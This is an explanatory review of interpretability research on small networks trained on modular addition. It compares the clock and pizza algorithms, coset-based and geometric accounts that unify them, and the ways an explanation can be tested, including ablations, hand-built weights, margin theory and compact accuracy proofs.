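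They also deleted everything from the embeddings except the principal components, the directions in which the embeddings varied most. Each pair of these directions contained one circle. With one circle left, Model A got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. With three circles it got 91.4% right, less than the 99.7% it achieved without its companion circles, perhaps because that experiment left smaller parts of the embeddings in place. Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b, and it reached 100% with three circles. Model A's failures are the best evidence that its circles work as pizzas, because the formula predicts that a single circle should fail on those sums.

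After isolating each of Model A's main circles, Zhong and colleagues compared both formulas with all 205,379 logits. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. The clock formula fits this well because the two formulas differ by only one factor. *Grokking Can Be Steered*, a study from November 2026, reports that clock waves explain 81% of the variance even in artificial logits calculated from the pizza formula. A researcher who fitted only the clock formula to a pizza network could easily accept it as correct.

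The measurements also work less well on other networks than on these two. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and pizza networks use one algorithm. It reports both measurements, calculated over every combination of a, b and c. Many scores for constant and ordinary attention overlapped, and neither measurement always separated the two designs.

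### Attention and width

Model A and Model B are two ends of a range. To study the networks between them, Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and ordinary attention in a proportion they called the attention rate, which is 0 for constant attention and 1 for ordinary attention. (Yip and colleagues reverse this scale in their summary.) Zhong and colleagues trained many one-layer networks with rates chosen at random, first with embeddings of 128 numbers and then with embeddings of 32 to 512. They trained each network for 20,000 epochs on 80% of the 3,481 sums and kept only the networks that got all the remaining sums right.

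Among the networks with circular embeddings, those with low attention rates mostly used the pizza algorithm and those with high rates mostly used the clock algorithm. The change was so sharp that Zhong and colleagues called it a phase transition. It happened at higher attention rates in wider networks, and the boundary between the algorithms was almost straight on a plot of width against attention rate. The transition also appeared when they replaced ReLU with a smoother function, gave the two inputs separate embeddings or added an "=" symbol.

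"The Clock and the Pizza" proposes that a network comes to rely on whichever of its parts is more capable. Attention lets the network multiply, but each share of attention is a single number however wide the network is. The other layers become more powerful as width increases, so wider networks still learn the pizza algorithm at higher attention rates. This is plausible, but the main evidence for it is the pattern it is meant to explain.

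If greater width favours pizzas, a wide enough network should be able to learn one even with ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues confirmed this prediction by training networks of width 1,024 at attention rate 1. After several attempts, they obtained a pizza with a gradient symmetry of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. A network with ordinary attention therefore isn't necessarily a clock.

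Zhong and colleagues expect hybrid networks near the boundary, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas. A network can also change during training. In one network with ordinary attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early and then gradually faded.

### Networks without circles

Zhong and colleagues left most of the successful networks out of this comparison. They scored how well each of the four largest principal components of a network's embeddings followed a single wave, and kept the network only if the scores averaged at least 99.5%. This test was passed by 34.31% of the one-layer networks, 9.95% of those with two layers, 11.55% of those with three and 6.08% of those with four.

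Some of the excluded networks had clearly learned something else. In one, the main direction of the embeddings arranged the numbers along a line, and in another the embeddings traced a looping three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add, although each network got every held-out sum right.

The two thirds of one-layer networks that fell below the threshold may still have used known algorithms. The threshold is strict, so some may have missed it because their circles were slightly irregular. A principal component can also mix waves from two circles of similar size, which would lower the score even if both circles were perfect. The percentages measure how often the clean descriptions apply without further work, which is less often in deeper networks.

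The choice between algorithms depends on how a network receives its inputs, as well as on whether attention can multiply. Zhong and colleagues trained several simpler networks with no attention. Some added the two embeddings before the first ReLU layer, while another placed them side by side, so that the layer could give each its own weights. With one layer of ReLU neurons, the side-by-side version was more likely to have non-circular embeddings and generally had a very high distance irrelevance. Although it had no attention to multiply with, it usually did not behave like a pizza. If a network has to add its embeddings before any nonlinear step, and those embeddings lie on a circle, the factor cos(w(a−b)/2) appears automatically. A network that receives the embeddings side by side does not have to add them first.

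### Random starts and learning rules

Chance also helps to explain why networks of the same design, trained on the same sums, can use the same algorithm but end up with different sets of frequencies. He et al. trace this to the random weights each neuron has before training, which contain a little of every frequency. During training, one frequency grows exponentially faster than the others, until the neuron responds to almost nothing else. It tends to be the one that starts out strongest and whose input and output waves are already closest to the required alignment. He et al. proved this for a simplified version of training.

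*Grokking Can Be Steered* examines another influence, the learning rule, which comprises the method that calculates a correction for each weight and the optimiser that turns these corrections into weight changes. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues trained networks with two layers of 256 ReLU neurons to add modulo 31. The networks could fit the training sums with every learning rule compared, but with some rules they only memorised them. For example, feedback alignment, which sends corrections back through fixed random weights instead of the network's own, left accuracy on unseen sums near zero after 15,000 epochs.

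The rules that generalised differed mainly in how many neurons contributed to the computation. The usual method, backpropagation with the Adam optimiser, gives some neurons much stronger corrections than others. Weight decay then shrinks the neurons with weak corrections until they hardly contribute. Sager and colleagues rescaled the corrections to be the same size for every neuron in the first layer. In the table, "effective neurons" measures how evenly the outgoing weights are spread across the layer. It would be 256 if every neuron had outgoing weights of the same size.

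| Result | Usual rule | Equalised corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Effective neurons, out of 256 | 154 | 254 |
| Accuracy on unseen sums | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Neurons removable with accuracy still above 90%, weakest first | 62% | 20% |
| Epochs needed to learn subtraction afterwards | 640 | 1,540 |

A network trained from scratch needed 1,410 epochs to learn subtraction, so earlier training on addition helped only the network with the more concentrated circuit. Much of that network's advantage came from spare neurons that it could use for subtraction.

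Sager and colleagues tested their explanation by adjusting each neuron's weight decay while leaving the corrections unchanged. This spread the circuit just as widely. When they rescaled both together, keeping the balance between them the same, the circuit remained concentrated. They also reorganised a fully trained network by switching it to equalised corrections. Within 300 epochs, its circuit had spread over nearly the whole layer, while accuracy on unseen sums stayed above 98%.

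These results concern the size of the circuit and do not show that the learning rule can determine whether a network learns the clock or the pizza algorithm. Every rule that generalised produced networks with a distance irrelevance above 0.97, and adding pizza terms to the fitted formula for the logits explained almost no extra variance. Sager and colleagues conclude that all these networks use the same algorithm, based on waves in a + b. The waves explained only 42% to 68% of the variance in the logits for most rules. But for both rules in the table, a formula made only of these waves, fitted to the training sums, got every unseen sum right.

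The lack of pizzas may also be due more to the design of the networks than to the learning rules. These networks receive their two inputs side by side, and Zhong and colleagues had already found that similar designs tend to have a high distance irrelevance. Transformers near the boundary between clocks and pizzas would be a better test of whether learning rules can affect the choice of algorithm, because even a small effect might be enough to change which one they learn.

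### The task does not determine the label

Someone testing an interpretability method can't infer a network's algorithm from the fact that it was trained on addition modulo 59. The network may use the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm, a mixture of the two, or something that nobody has worked out. A method that finds a pizza where the tester expected a clock may therefore be correct. A list of the neurons involved may not apply even to another network that uses the same algorithm.

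Networks can also learn to sort lists in different ways. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) found two solutions, only one of which also works on lists of lengths not seen in training. Longer lists can therefore reveal a difference that ordinary test lists would miss. Modular addition offers no such check, because once a network gets the whole table right, there are no other sums to test it on.

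## Are the clock and pizza solutions two algorithms or one?

The clock and the pizza became a standard counterexample to the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks end up with similar internal solutions. If the hypothesis held, explaining one network would explain much about others. In 2025, researchers based mainly at McGill University tried to remove the counterexample. In May, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, accepted that clocks and pizzas can differ in detail but argued that both carry out one more general scheme. In December, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues made the stronger claim that the two kinds of network hardly differ even in detail, and that trained networks do not use the clock.

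### Finding a sum from its remainders

The general scheme builds on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, to compute 8 + 11 modulo 15, we can work with remainders after division by 3 and by 5, because 15 = 3 × 5. Both numbers leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, and 2 + 2 = 4 leaves remainder 1, so the answer must be 1, 4, 7, 10 or 13. When divided by 5, they leave remainders 3 and 1, which add to 4, so the answer must be 4, 9 or 14. Only 4 is on both lists. The theorem guarantees exactly one such number whenever the smaller moduli have no common factor.

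Each list is a coset, and a wave of the right frequency can represent it. On a circle with frequency 5, the numbers 0 to 14 occupy only three positions, one for each remainder after division by 3. With frequency 3 they occupy five, one for each remainder after division by 5. A network could therefore score each candidate answer by adding two waves, one of each frequency, that both peak at 4.

This doesn't work directly for a prime modulus such as 59, where every number has its own position on every circle. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset as a run of neighbouring positions on a circle. Which numbers are neighbours depends on the frequency. With modulus 15 and frequency 4, numbers that differ by 4 are neighbours, so the seven positions centred on 4 hold 7, 11, 0, 4, 8, 12 and 1. With frequency 1, they hold 1 to 7. The two runs share three numbers (1, 4 and 7),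 but each wave is highest in the middle of its run, so the sum of the waves is still highest at 4. The table gives the sum of the two waves for each possible error in the answer.

| Error in the answer | Frequencies 3 and 5 (exact cosets) | Frequencies 1 and 4 (approximate cosets) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −0.19 | 0.81 |
| 2 | −1.31 | −0.31 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| 4 | −0.19 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.50 | −1 |
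| 6 | 1.31 | −1.62 |
| 7 | −1.31 | −0.31 |

The approximate cosets actually do better here. The right answer wins by 1.19, compared with 0.69 for the exact ones.

### Why a few frequencies are enough

A number n has at most log₂ n prime factors, so the Chinese Remainder Theorem splits a problem modulo n into at most log₂ n smaller ones. McCracken and colleagues found that the approximate version also needs only about log n frequencies.

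A wrong answer is hard to tell from the right one only if nearly every circle puts the two close together. On a circle with a random frequency, the chance that a particular wrong answer is within 45° of the right one is about one in four, so the chance that this happens on all of m circles is about 1/4ᵐ. With n possible answers, we should expect roughly n/4ᵐ wrong answers to be this close on every circle. This number falls below one when m exceeds the base-4 logarithm of n, which is about 3 for a modulus of 59 and only about 13 for a modulus of 59 million.

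The bound in the paper is more careful. If the waves are equally strong and their frequencies are random, then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats all others by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With ρ = 1/2 and δ ≈ 0.156, this reduces to m > ln n, which is m > 4.7 for the modulus of 113 that Nanda and colleagues used. Their main network had five key frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues give a range of three to eight for the networks in that study. The derivation is partly heuristic because it uses an approximation to the cosine that is accurate only near the peak. It also assumes the clock's logits. In a pizza network, each circle contributes less for some pairs of inputs, so the same number of circles may give a smaller margin.

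McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs with moduli up to 4,999 and transformers with moduli up to 4,013. As predicted, the number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus, whether the transformers used constant or ordinary attention.

MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding are an important exception, as they use about n/2 frequencies, which is nearly all of them. Adding an embedding or a second layer reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why. They also point out that a network can use fewer than log n frequencies, and that even one can suffice, although single-frequency solutions have small margins and rarely appear. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) gives a theory in which strong enough weight decay favours a single circle, because a two-dimensional solution needs smaller weights.

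### The simple-neuron model

All of this assumes that each neuron deals in waves of one frequency. In what McCracken and colleagues call the simple-neuron model, a neuron's pre-activation is

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

where w depends on the frequency as before, and the phases φ₁ and φ₂ can differ from neuron to neuron. The output weights form another wave of the same frequency.

To test the model, they replaced the neurons of trained networks with fitted formulas across a grid of learning rates and weight decays, with ten random seeds for each combination. MLPs with up to four layers kept 100% accuracy over much of the grid. In transformers, the formula fitted the first layer of neurons well, but fitting later layers also required waves in a + b.

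In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues contrast the simple-neuron formula with the 2023 account by Nanda and colleagues, who fitted products of waves to the neurons. The two accounts disagree less than they appear to, because Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' values after ReLU, which creates products out of a sum, whereas the simple-neuron formula describes the values before ReLU.

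The evidence for waves is good, but the step from waves to approximate cosets adds little. A wave is positive on one run of positions around its circle, so a ReLU neuron that receives a wave must be active on an approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that their proof is short because they defined "approximate coset" to fit such neurons. The definition is also loose enough to include the whole circle.

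A sharper test would be whether networks prefer exact cosets when the modulus has factors, but the results are mixed. With modulus 66, networks of every design favoured frequencies that give exact cosets. With modulus 91, which is 7 × 13, 100,000 runs of an MLP showed no such preference. McCracken and colleagues take the preference as a sign that networks tend towards something like the Chinese Remainder Theorem, and its absence as a sign that approximate cosets work just as well. These results are weak evidence for the scheme if either outcome counts in its favour.

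The analysis does help explain why some networks' embeddings trace looping curves instead of circles, a question Zhong and colleagues left open. McCracken and colleagues plotted the embeddings of a network trained with modulus 91, two principal components at a time. Two components with the same frequency gave a circle, and two with different frequencies gave a looping curve. Some of the networks that Zhong and colleagues set aside as non-circular may therefore have had ordinary circles, but the plots paired components from different circles.

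### Discs and tori

The December paper asks what all the neurons of one frequency receive when we consider them together. Suppose first that each neuron has the same phase φ for both inputs. Its pre-activation is then

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

The neurons have different phases but share the two sums in brackets, so their pre-activations depend on the inputs only through those two numbers, however many neurons there are. The sums are twice the coordinates of the midpoint in the pizza algorithm. If we plot them for every pair of inputs, the points fill a disc.

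If the two phases vary independently, the neurons carry four numbers: cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. The pairs (a, b) then lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, because a and b each move round their own circle. Adding the matching coordinates for a and b turns the torus into the disc, which is why Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the disc as a flattened torus.

They prove that simple neurons give one of these two shapes, under some conditions on how the phases are distributed. The clock algorithm would instead put the attention step's output on a circle, at the angle w(a + b), which can't happen under those conditions. They conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice", because trained networks nearly always meet the conditions.

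The theorem adds little to this argument, because accepting the simple-neuron formula for first-layer neurons already rules out the clock. The formula adds a wave in a to a wave in b, whereas in the clock algorithm attention has already multiplied them. The conclusion is therefore only as strong as the evidence that real neurons follow the formula and that the formula misses nothing important.

### The evidence from trained networks

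The strongest evidence comes from Model A and Model B, which Zhong and colleagues had released. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined one group of neurons from each, with frequency 17 in the pizza network and 21 in the clock network. In both groups, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in the pre-activations. A perfect clock would also need only two components, so this result doesn't rule out a clock. But a clock's points would lie on a circle, and in both networks they filled a disc.

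They also trained two kinds of MLP for comparison. The kind given the sum of the two embeddings produced a disc, while the kind given the two embeddings side by side produced a torus, with about a quarter of the variance in each of four components.

To check that this was typical, they trained many networks with one hidden layer and modulus 59 and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. A neuron whose two phases are equal should respond most to a pair with a = b. One passage in the paper suggests a total of 703 networks, but two appendices give 703 for each of the four designs, or 2,812 in total. The table gives the maximum mean discrepancy between designs, a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical.

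| Designs compared | Discrepancy |
|---|---|
| Constant attention and ordinary attention | 0.034 |
| Summed embeddings and constant attention | 0.097 |
| Summed embeddings and ordinary attention | 0.124 |
| Ordinary attention and side-by-side embeddings | 0.172 |
| Constant attention and side-by-side embeddings | 0.199 |
| Summed embeddings and side-by-side embeddings | 0.289 |

By this measure, the two attention designs are the most alike, and the side-by-side MLP differs more from both. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the two attention designs. A figure caption gives 0.0237 using the peak of each neuron's activity and 0.0181 using its centre, while a table gives 0.0338 and 0.0210. None of these would change the ranking. The differences are small but statistically significant, so the two designs have similar but not identical neurons.

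In their last test, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues counted holes to identify the shapes in networks with one, two and three layers, using 100 random seeds for each. A disc has no holes, a circle encloses one, and a torus has two independent loops and a hollow interior. A computer can estimate these numbers from a cloud of points, even in many dimensions. In the first layer, both attention designs and the summed MLP mostly had discs, while the side-by-side MLP had tori. In later layers, the first three designs had discs or circles, and the side-by-side MLP changed directly from tori to circles.

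This method often misses small holes. Whenever the researchers checked by hand logits that it had classed as a disc, they found a ring with a small hole. But the hole in a pure clock would be as wide as the circle itself, so the method should have found pure clocks in the first layer if they were common.

### Does the clock occur in practice?

In most of the networks with ordinary attention, the neurons receive something close to a plain sum of the embeddings. This is strong evidence against the version of the clock that Zhong and colleagues described, in which attention multiplies the waves so that the neurons receive the angle of a + b already computed.

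Nanda and colleagues gave a broader description, in which the network must form products of waves but either attention or the MLP can form them. In their main network, attention did so for only two of the five key frequencies. Finding that the MLP does most of the multiplying does not refute this description.

In an appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some first-layer neurons combine a simple-neuron term with a wave in a + b at the same frequency. They link this to a pattern that appears only in networks with ordinary attention, and describe attention as a weak nonlinearity. Attention therefore does naturally perform some multiplication before the MLP, though its contribution is minor.

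A component can matter even if it accounts for little of the variance. With only one circle left, Model A failed on pairs of inputs nearly opposite each other, but Model B did no worse on those pairs than on others. If Model B had only a disc, it should have had similar trouble. A small wave in a + b could explain why it didn't, since the wave would be as strong for these pairs as for any others. Removing the wave and retesting Model B on these pairs would show whether this is the reason, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues don't report doing this.

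The older measurements still show a difference. In the networks Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained, the discrepancy between constant and ordinary attention was 0.775 for gradient symmetry and 0.208 for distance irrelevance. They label these differences "very strong" and "moderate" in their tables, yet conclude in the text that the two designs are "very close to each other under all metrics".

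They argue that both measurements detect whether a neuron's two phases differ, because the summed and side-by-side MLPs are at opposite extremes on both. Networks with ordinary attention spread over a wide range between the extremes, depending on how far their neurons' phases separate and how well their frequencies complement one another. The clock and pizza solutions would then differ in degree, which fits the hybrids that Zhong and colleagues expected. This explanation is probably incomplete, because the two attention designs have such similar phases. The discrepancy between the designs is 0.034 for the neurons' peaks and 0.775 for the gradients. Discrepancies in different quantities are not strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that something besides phase is involved.

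Two networks can also have representations of the same shape without using the same algorithm, because later layers can use the same values in different ways. The two toy networks for absolute value both contained the neuron ReLU(x), with the same pre-activation for every x, but ablating it had different effects in each. *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, nevertheless infers directly from matching geometry and topology that the clock and pizza representations are equivalent.

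In another appendix, the December paper proposes that all four designs compute the same map from a torus to a circle, through different intermediate representations. That map is modular addition in geometric form, so every network that adds correctly computes it. Reaching the same result through different intermediate steps is also close to what people ordinarily mean by using different algorithms.

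The *Unifying* abstract describes a more moderate position, in which both designs contain both patterns. Pizza-like neurons come first, and clock-like waves in a + b appear in later layers and the logits. On this view, "clock" and "pizza" are mostly names for different stages of one computation. This position fits the evidence better than the claim that clocks never occur.

Zhong and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, and later papers use the labels differently. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), published ten months after the December paper, still describes the network that Nanda and colleagues studied as a clock. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) cites the clock and the pizza as proof that several solutions exist, and also cites the scheme that unifies them.

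### A vote among neurons

Neither 2025 paper explains exactly how the neurons of one frequency combine to produce an answer. He and colleagues explained this in February 2026 for a network that adds its inputs and has no attention. They replaced ReLU with squaring, which makes the mathematics easier, and accuracy stayed at 100% in their swapping experiment.

A neuron with phase φ for both inputs then produces

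(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ))² = 2 cos²(w(a−b)/2) · (1 + cos(w(a+b) + 2φ))

Its output weight for the answer c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). Multiplying the two gives the neuron's contribution to the logit:

cos²(w(a−b)/2) · [cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c) + 4φ)]

Only the first term in the square brackets favours the right answer. The other two depend on φ, so each neuron's contribution has its own bias. In wide networks, the phases within a frequency spread evenly around the circle, and these biases cancel when the contributions are added. He and colleagues call this majority voting.

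The factor in front does not cancel. It is the square of the pizza algorithm's factor, and it has a curious effect. Once the biased terms are gone, what remains equals

½ cos(w(a+b−c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a−c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b−c))

so each frequency also gives some support to the wrong answers 2a and 2b. For 3 + 7 with modulus 23, adding up all 11 frequencies gives 5.25 for the right answer, 10. It gives 2.38 for 6 and for 14, and −0.5 for everything else. The right answer always wins, and larger weights can make its probability as close to 1 as we like. The companion circles in Model A contribute −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals a negative wave at 2a plus a negative wave at 2b. They would therefore reduce these false peaks.

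This account supports the pizza formula and fills a gap in the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. McCracken and colleagues say they cannot yet prove how many neurons each frequency needs, but this account shows why each needs several with well-spread phases, so that their biases cancel. Voting is also a better description than intersecting cosets, because in the example with frequencies 1 and 4, three numbers belonged to both runs and only the total score separated them.

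The two accounts are compatible on the number of frequencies, even though the network of He and colleagues used all 11 and the logarithmic rule gives about three. That network had one hidden layer, and He and colleagues focused on inputs without a trainable embedding, which is the exceptional case where McCracken and colleagues also found nearly every frequency. In an ablation with a fixed number of neurons, He and colleagues found that using all the frequencies gave the largest margin, which is compatible with a few being enough. Their analysis can't settle whether transformers use clocks, because a network that adds its inputs before the first neuron can't multiply them there.

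### Which level a label describes

Much of the disagreement is about how much detail an algorithm's name should cover. McCracken and colleagues discuss it using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels: the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry it out. They place their scheme at the level of the problem, but every network that adds correctly solves the same problem, so the scheme is better understood as a loosely specified procedure. They compare it to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a network of points, which programmers can implement with different data structures.

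Described loosely, the clock and pizza solutions are the same. Both represent numbers on a few circles and add up waves that all peak together only at the right answer. They differ in how they obtain a wave in a + b. The clock multiplies waves directly, while the pizza averages two points and doubles the angle. Trained transformers with ordinary attention seem to use mostly the pizza method, with some of the clock method. Even two pizza networks usually differ in their individual neurons and frequencies.

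Each level of description supports different predictions. The general scheme predicts roughly how many frequencies a network will have. The clock and pizza formulas predict how Models A and B will behave differently when only one circle is left, which the general scheme does not. To predict the effect of ablating a particular neuron, researchers need an account of that network.

This affects anyone who uses these networks to score an interpretability method. If the answer key is just "clock", in Zhong and colleagues' sense, a method that reports that the first-layer neurons of Model B receive roughly the sum of the two embeddings would be scored as wrong, although later evidence suggests it is largely right. A method that reports only that the logits contain waves in a + b would be right about both models but would not distinguish them. A usable answer key therefore has to specify the layer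 and the level of detail as well as the name of the algorithm.

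## How can an explanation of a small network be confirmed?

The argument over clocks and pizzas was hard to settle partly because researchers tested their accounts in different ways. There are five main tests of an explanation of a small network, and passing each one supports a different conclusion.

| Test | What passing it shows |
|---|---|
| Another team re-analyses the network or others like it | The finding does not depend on one team's choices or one random seed |
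| Researchers remove or change parts of the network | The output depends on those parts roughly as the explanation predicts |
| Researchers build weights by hand from the explanation | The proposed mechanism can do the task |
| Theorists derive the solution | Training has a reason to favour the mechanism, if the theory's assumptions hold |
| Researchers prove a level of accuracy from the explanation | The explanation covers enough of one particular network to guarantee many of its answers |

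The order reflects strength only roughly. Hand-built weights and theory don't involve looking inside a trained network, so they are evidence about such a network only when someone also compares them with its weights.

### Re-analysis and intervention

Further analysis can reverse a conclusion based on a good fit. Yip and colleagues fitted the clock and pizza formulas to the logits of a transformer with constant attention, and the clock formula explained 98% of the variance while the pizza formula explained 86%. When they isolated the contribution of the absolute-value half of ReLU to the logits, the pizza formula explained 99% and the clock formula 85%. The network was using the pizza algorithm, but the companion circles had made the clock formula fit its full logits better.

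They also checked how often their account held across 151 networks trained from different random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. In 78 of those 100, the output phases were also close to twice the input phases at every key frequency, as the account requires. The other 73 networks, about half of the total, did not fully pass both checks, though many failed only slightly.

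Re-analysis is weaker confirmation when the second team uses the first team's tools. Most studies of modular addition look for waves, so they could all overlook a mechanism that doesn't use waves.

Interventions can show that a network depends on something, which a good fit cannot show. But several explanations often predict the same effect. Nanda and colleagues found that removing ten wave patterns from the neurons' output ruined their network's answers. Any explanation in which the output weights use those patterns predicts this result, regardless of how the MLP produces them. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained to combine permutations. They got similar intervention results even from a network that the explanation under test could not fit.

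### Building the weights by hand

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives a formula for weights that perform modular addition. The network is simpler than a transformer, with no attention or trainable embedding. It receives the two numbers side by side, and its single layer of neurons squares the pre-activations instead of applying ReLU.

A neuron with frequency k contributes this to the logit for the answer c, leaving out constant factors:

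(cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂))² · cos(wc + φ₃)

Multiplying this out gives a sum of waves, including

½ cos(w(a+b−c) + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃)

Gromov chose φ₁ and φ₂ at random and set φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂. The phases then cancel in one of each neuron's waves, so that wave peaks at the right answer. The other waves keep random phases and nearly cancel one another when the network has many neurons. Adding up all the frequencies gives the right answer a high score and the wrong answers equal, lower scores.

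The random phases matter because, if φ₁ and φ₂ were equal, the waves that peak at 2a and 2b would also lose their phases and produce the false peaks in the analysis by He and colleagues.

Gromov then trained networks of the same design and compared them with the formula. The trained weights were close to single waves, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered tightly around zero. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula needs, because training can find phases that cancel better than random ones. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends the formula to sums of many terms and reports similar periodic weights in a 5,000-neuron network that learned to add four numbers modulo 11.

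A hand-built network can also show that an explanation is incomplete. For (a+b)² modulo 97, a network built from Gromov's formula gets only about 51% of answers right. Every nonzero square has two square roots modulo 97, and the formula accounts for only one of them. The trained network's outputs accounted for both, so it had learned something the formula leaves out.

Yip and colleagues object that Gromov showed only that the trained weights were roughly single-frequency, which would also be true if the network used a different algorithm. Their objection overlooks the evidence about phases, but Gromov did not measure how much of a trained network's output the formula explains. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) describes the result more narrowly, as showing that a network with squaring neurons could implement the algorithm in the limit of infinite width.

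The formula does not establish what a ReLU transformer learns. Gromov found that the same weights also work with ReLU, given more neurons, but had no proof of this. A proof would show only that a ReLU network could add this way. The formula uses every frequency, 48 for modulus 97, while the transformers that Nanda and colleagues examined used between three and five. It also has no counterpart to attention or to a shared embedding.

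Swaroop's rebuilt networks came closer to testing trained networks because they used the trained networks' frequencies and phases, but some rebuilt networks added correctly when the originals did not.

### Deriving the solution from theory

Gromov's formula does not explain why training finds these weights when others would also work. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) explains this for the same kind of network, with squaring neurons and no attention.

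A network's margin on one sum is the right answer's logit minus the highest wrong one, and its margin on the whole task is the smallest of these over all sums. Multiplying every weight by the same number greater than 1 would enlarge the margin without changing any answer, so the total size of the weights is held fixed when looking for the network with the largest margin. An earlier theorem shows that as the penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero, the networks that best satisfy the training objective approach this maximum.

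The central step in the proof concerns a single neuron. Its average contribution to the margin over all sums is a total of one term per frequency. With the best phases, each term is proportional to the product of that frequency's strengths in the neuron's weights for a, for b and for c.

If a neuron puts all its weight into one frequency, with a strength of 1 in each of the three places, the product of the strengths is 1. If it splits the weight equally between two frequencies without increasing the total size, each strength falls to 1/√2, or about 0.707. Each frequency's product is then about 0.354, and the two add up to about 0.707. A neuron therefore does best with a single frequency. Morwani and colleagues complete the proof by combining such neurons so that every sum has the same margin.

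For a prime modulus p greater than 2 and at least 4(p−1) neurons, the largest margin is

√(2/27) / (√p · (p−1))

In every network that achieves the maximum margin, each neuron uses one frequency, its phases satisfy Gromov's condition, and the network as a whole uses all (p−1)/2 frequencies. Morwani and colleagues also construct weights that get every sum right without concentrating on single frequencies, but these have a smaller margin. They prove related results for sparse parity and for some groups.

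The theorem is a stronger result than a hand-built solution because it describes every network with the largest margin. But it rests on assumptions that don't hold for the transformers. It assumes squaring neurons and training on all the sums. It also measures the size of the weights by adding up the cubes of the neurons' weight lengths, whereas ordinary weight decay corresponds to adding up the squares. And training may not reach a network with the largest margin.

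In experiments with modulus 71, a network with squaring neurons and the matching penalty had almost all the strength of each neuron's input weights in one frequency, as the theorem predicts. With ReLU and the ordinary penalty, the strongest frequency typically had about 90% of the strength.

The prediction that a network uses every frequency fails for the transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied, but it fits the MLPs without trainable embeddings in which McCracken and colleagues found nearly every frequency. Tan and colleagues started from different assumptions and derived a preference for a single circle. So theory can explain why waves are a good solution, but predictions about which waves a network should use depend heavily on the details of the theory.

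### Proving accuracy from the explanation

A compact proof tests an explanation against one trained network's weights and must allow for every part of the network that the explanation omits. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

Researchers write a program, the verifier, that reads the network's weights and uses the explanation to calculate a number. They also prove, once, that this number is a lower bound on the network's true accuracy. Wu and colleagues stress that the bound must hold even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can make the bound low but not wrong. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of calculation the verifier does.

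Two verifiers require no understanding of the network. One always returns zero, which is a valid but useless lower bound on accuracy. The other, brute force, runs the network on every input and gets the exact accuracy. An explanation is useful here only if it produces a bound well above zero with much less computation than brute force.

To see how an explanation can help, suppose a simplified network that follows the explanation exactly gives the right answer a logit 5 higher than any other. If each of the real network's logits can differ from the simplified network's by at most 2, the right answer still leads by at least 1, and the verifier can count the input as correct. If they can differ by 3, the lead might disappear, so the verifier must count the input as wrong even if the real network gets it right.

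Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy. The researchers' explanation is that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it. The head then copies the numbers it attends to into the logits, so the largest number usually contributes the most to them.

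Brute force requires checking 64⁴ sequences, or about 16.8 million. The first shortcut relies on attention averaging information from the four positions. For example, in the sequence 5, 9, 40, 12, the maximum is 40 and the last number is 12. If the network is right on every sequence that keeps that maximum and last number and fills the other places with 40s, 12s and copies of either 5 or 9, it must also be right on the original. The verifier therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers.

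Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. For example, the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size, so a single list of 64 values can replace most of a 64 × 64 table. The verifier can also group numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst case for the whole group. For anything still unexplained, it assumes the values that would hurt the network's performance most.

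| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Smaller numbers grouped together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder estimate | 2 million | 34.9% |

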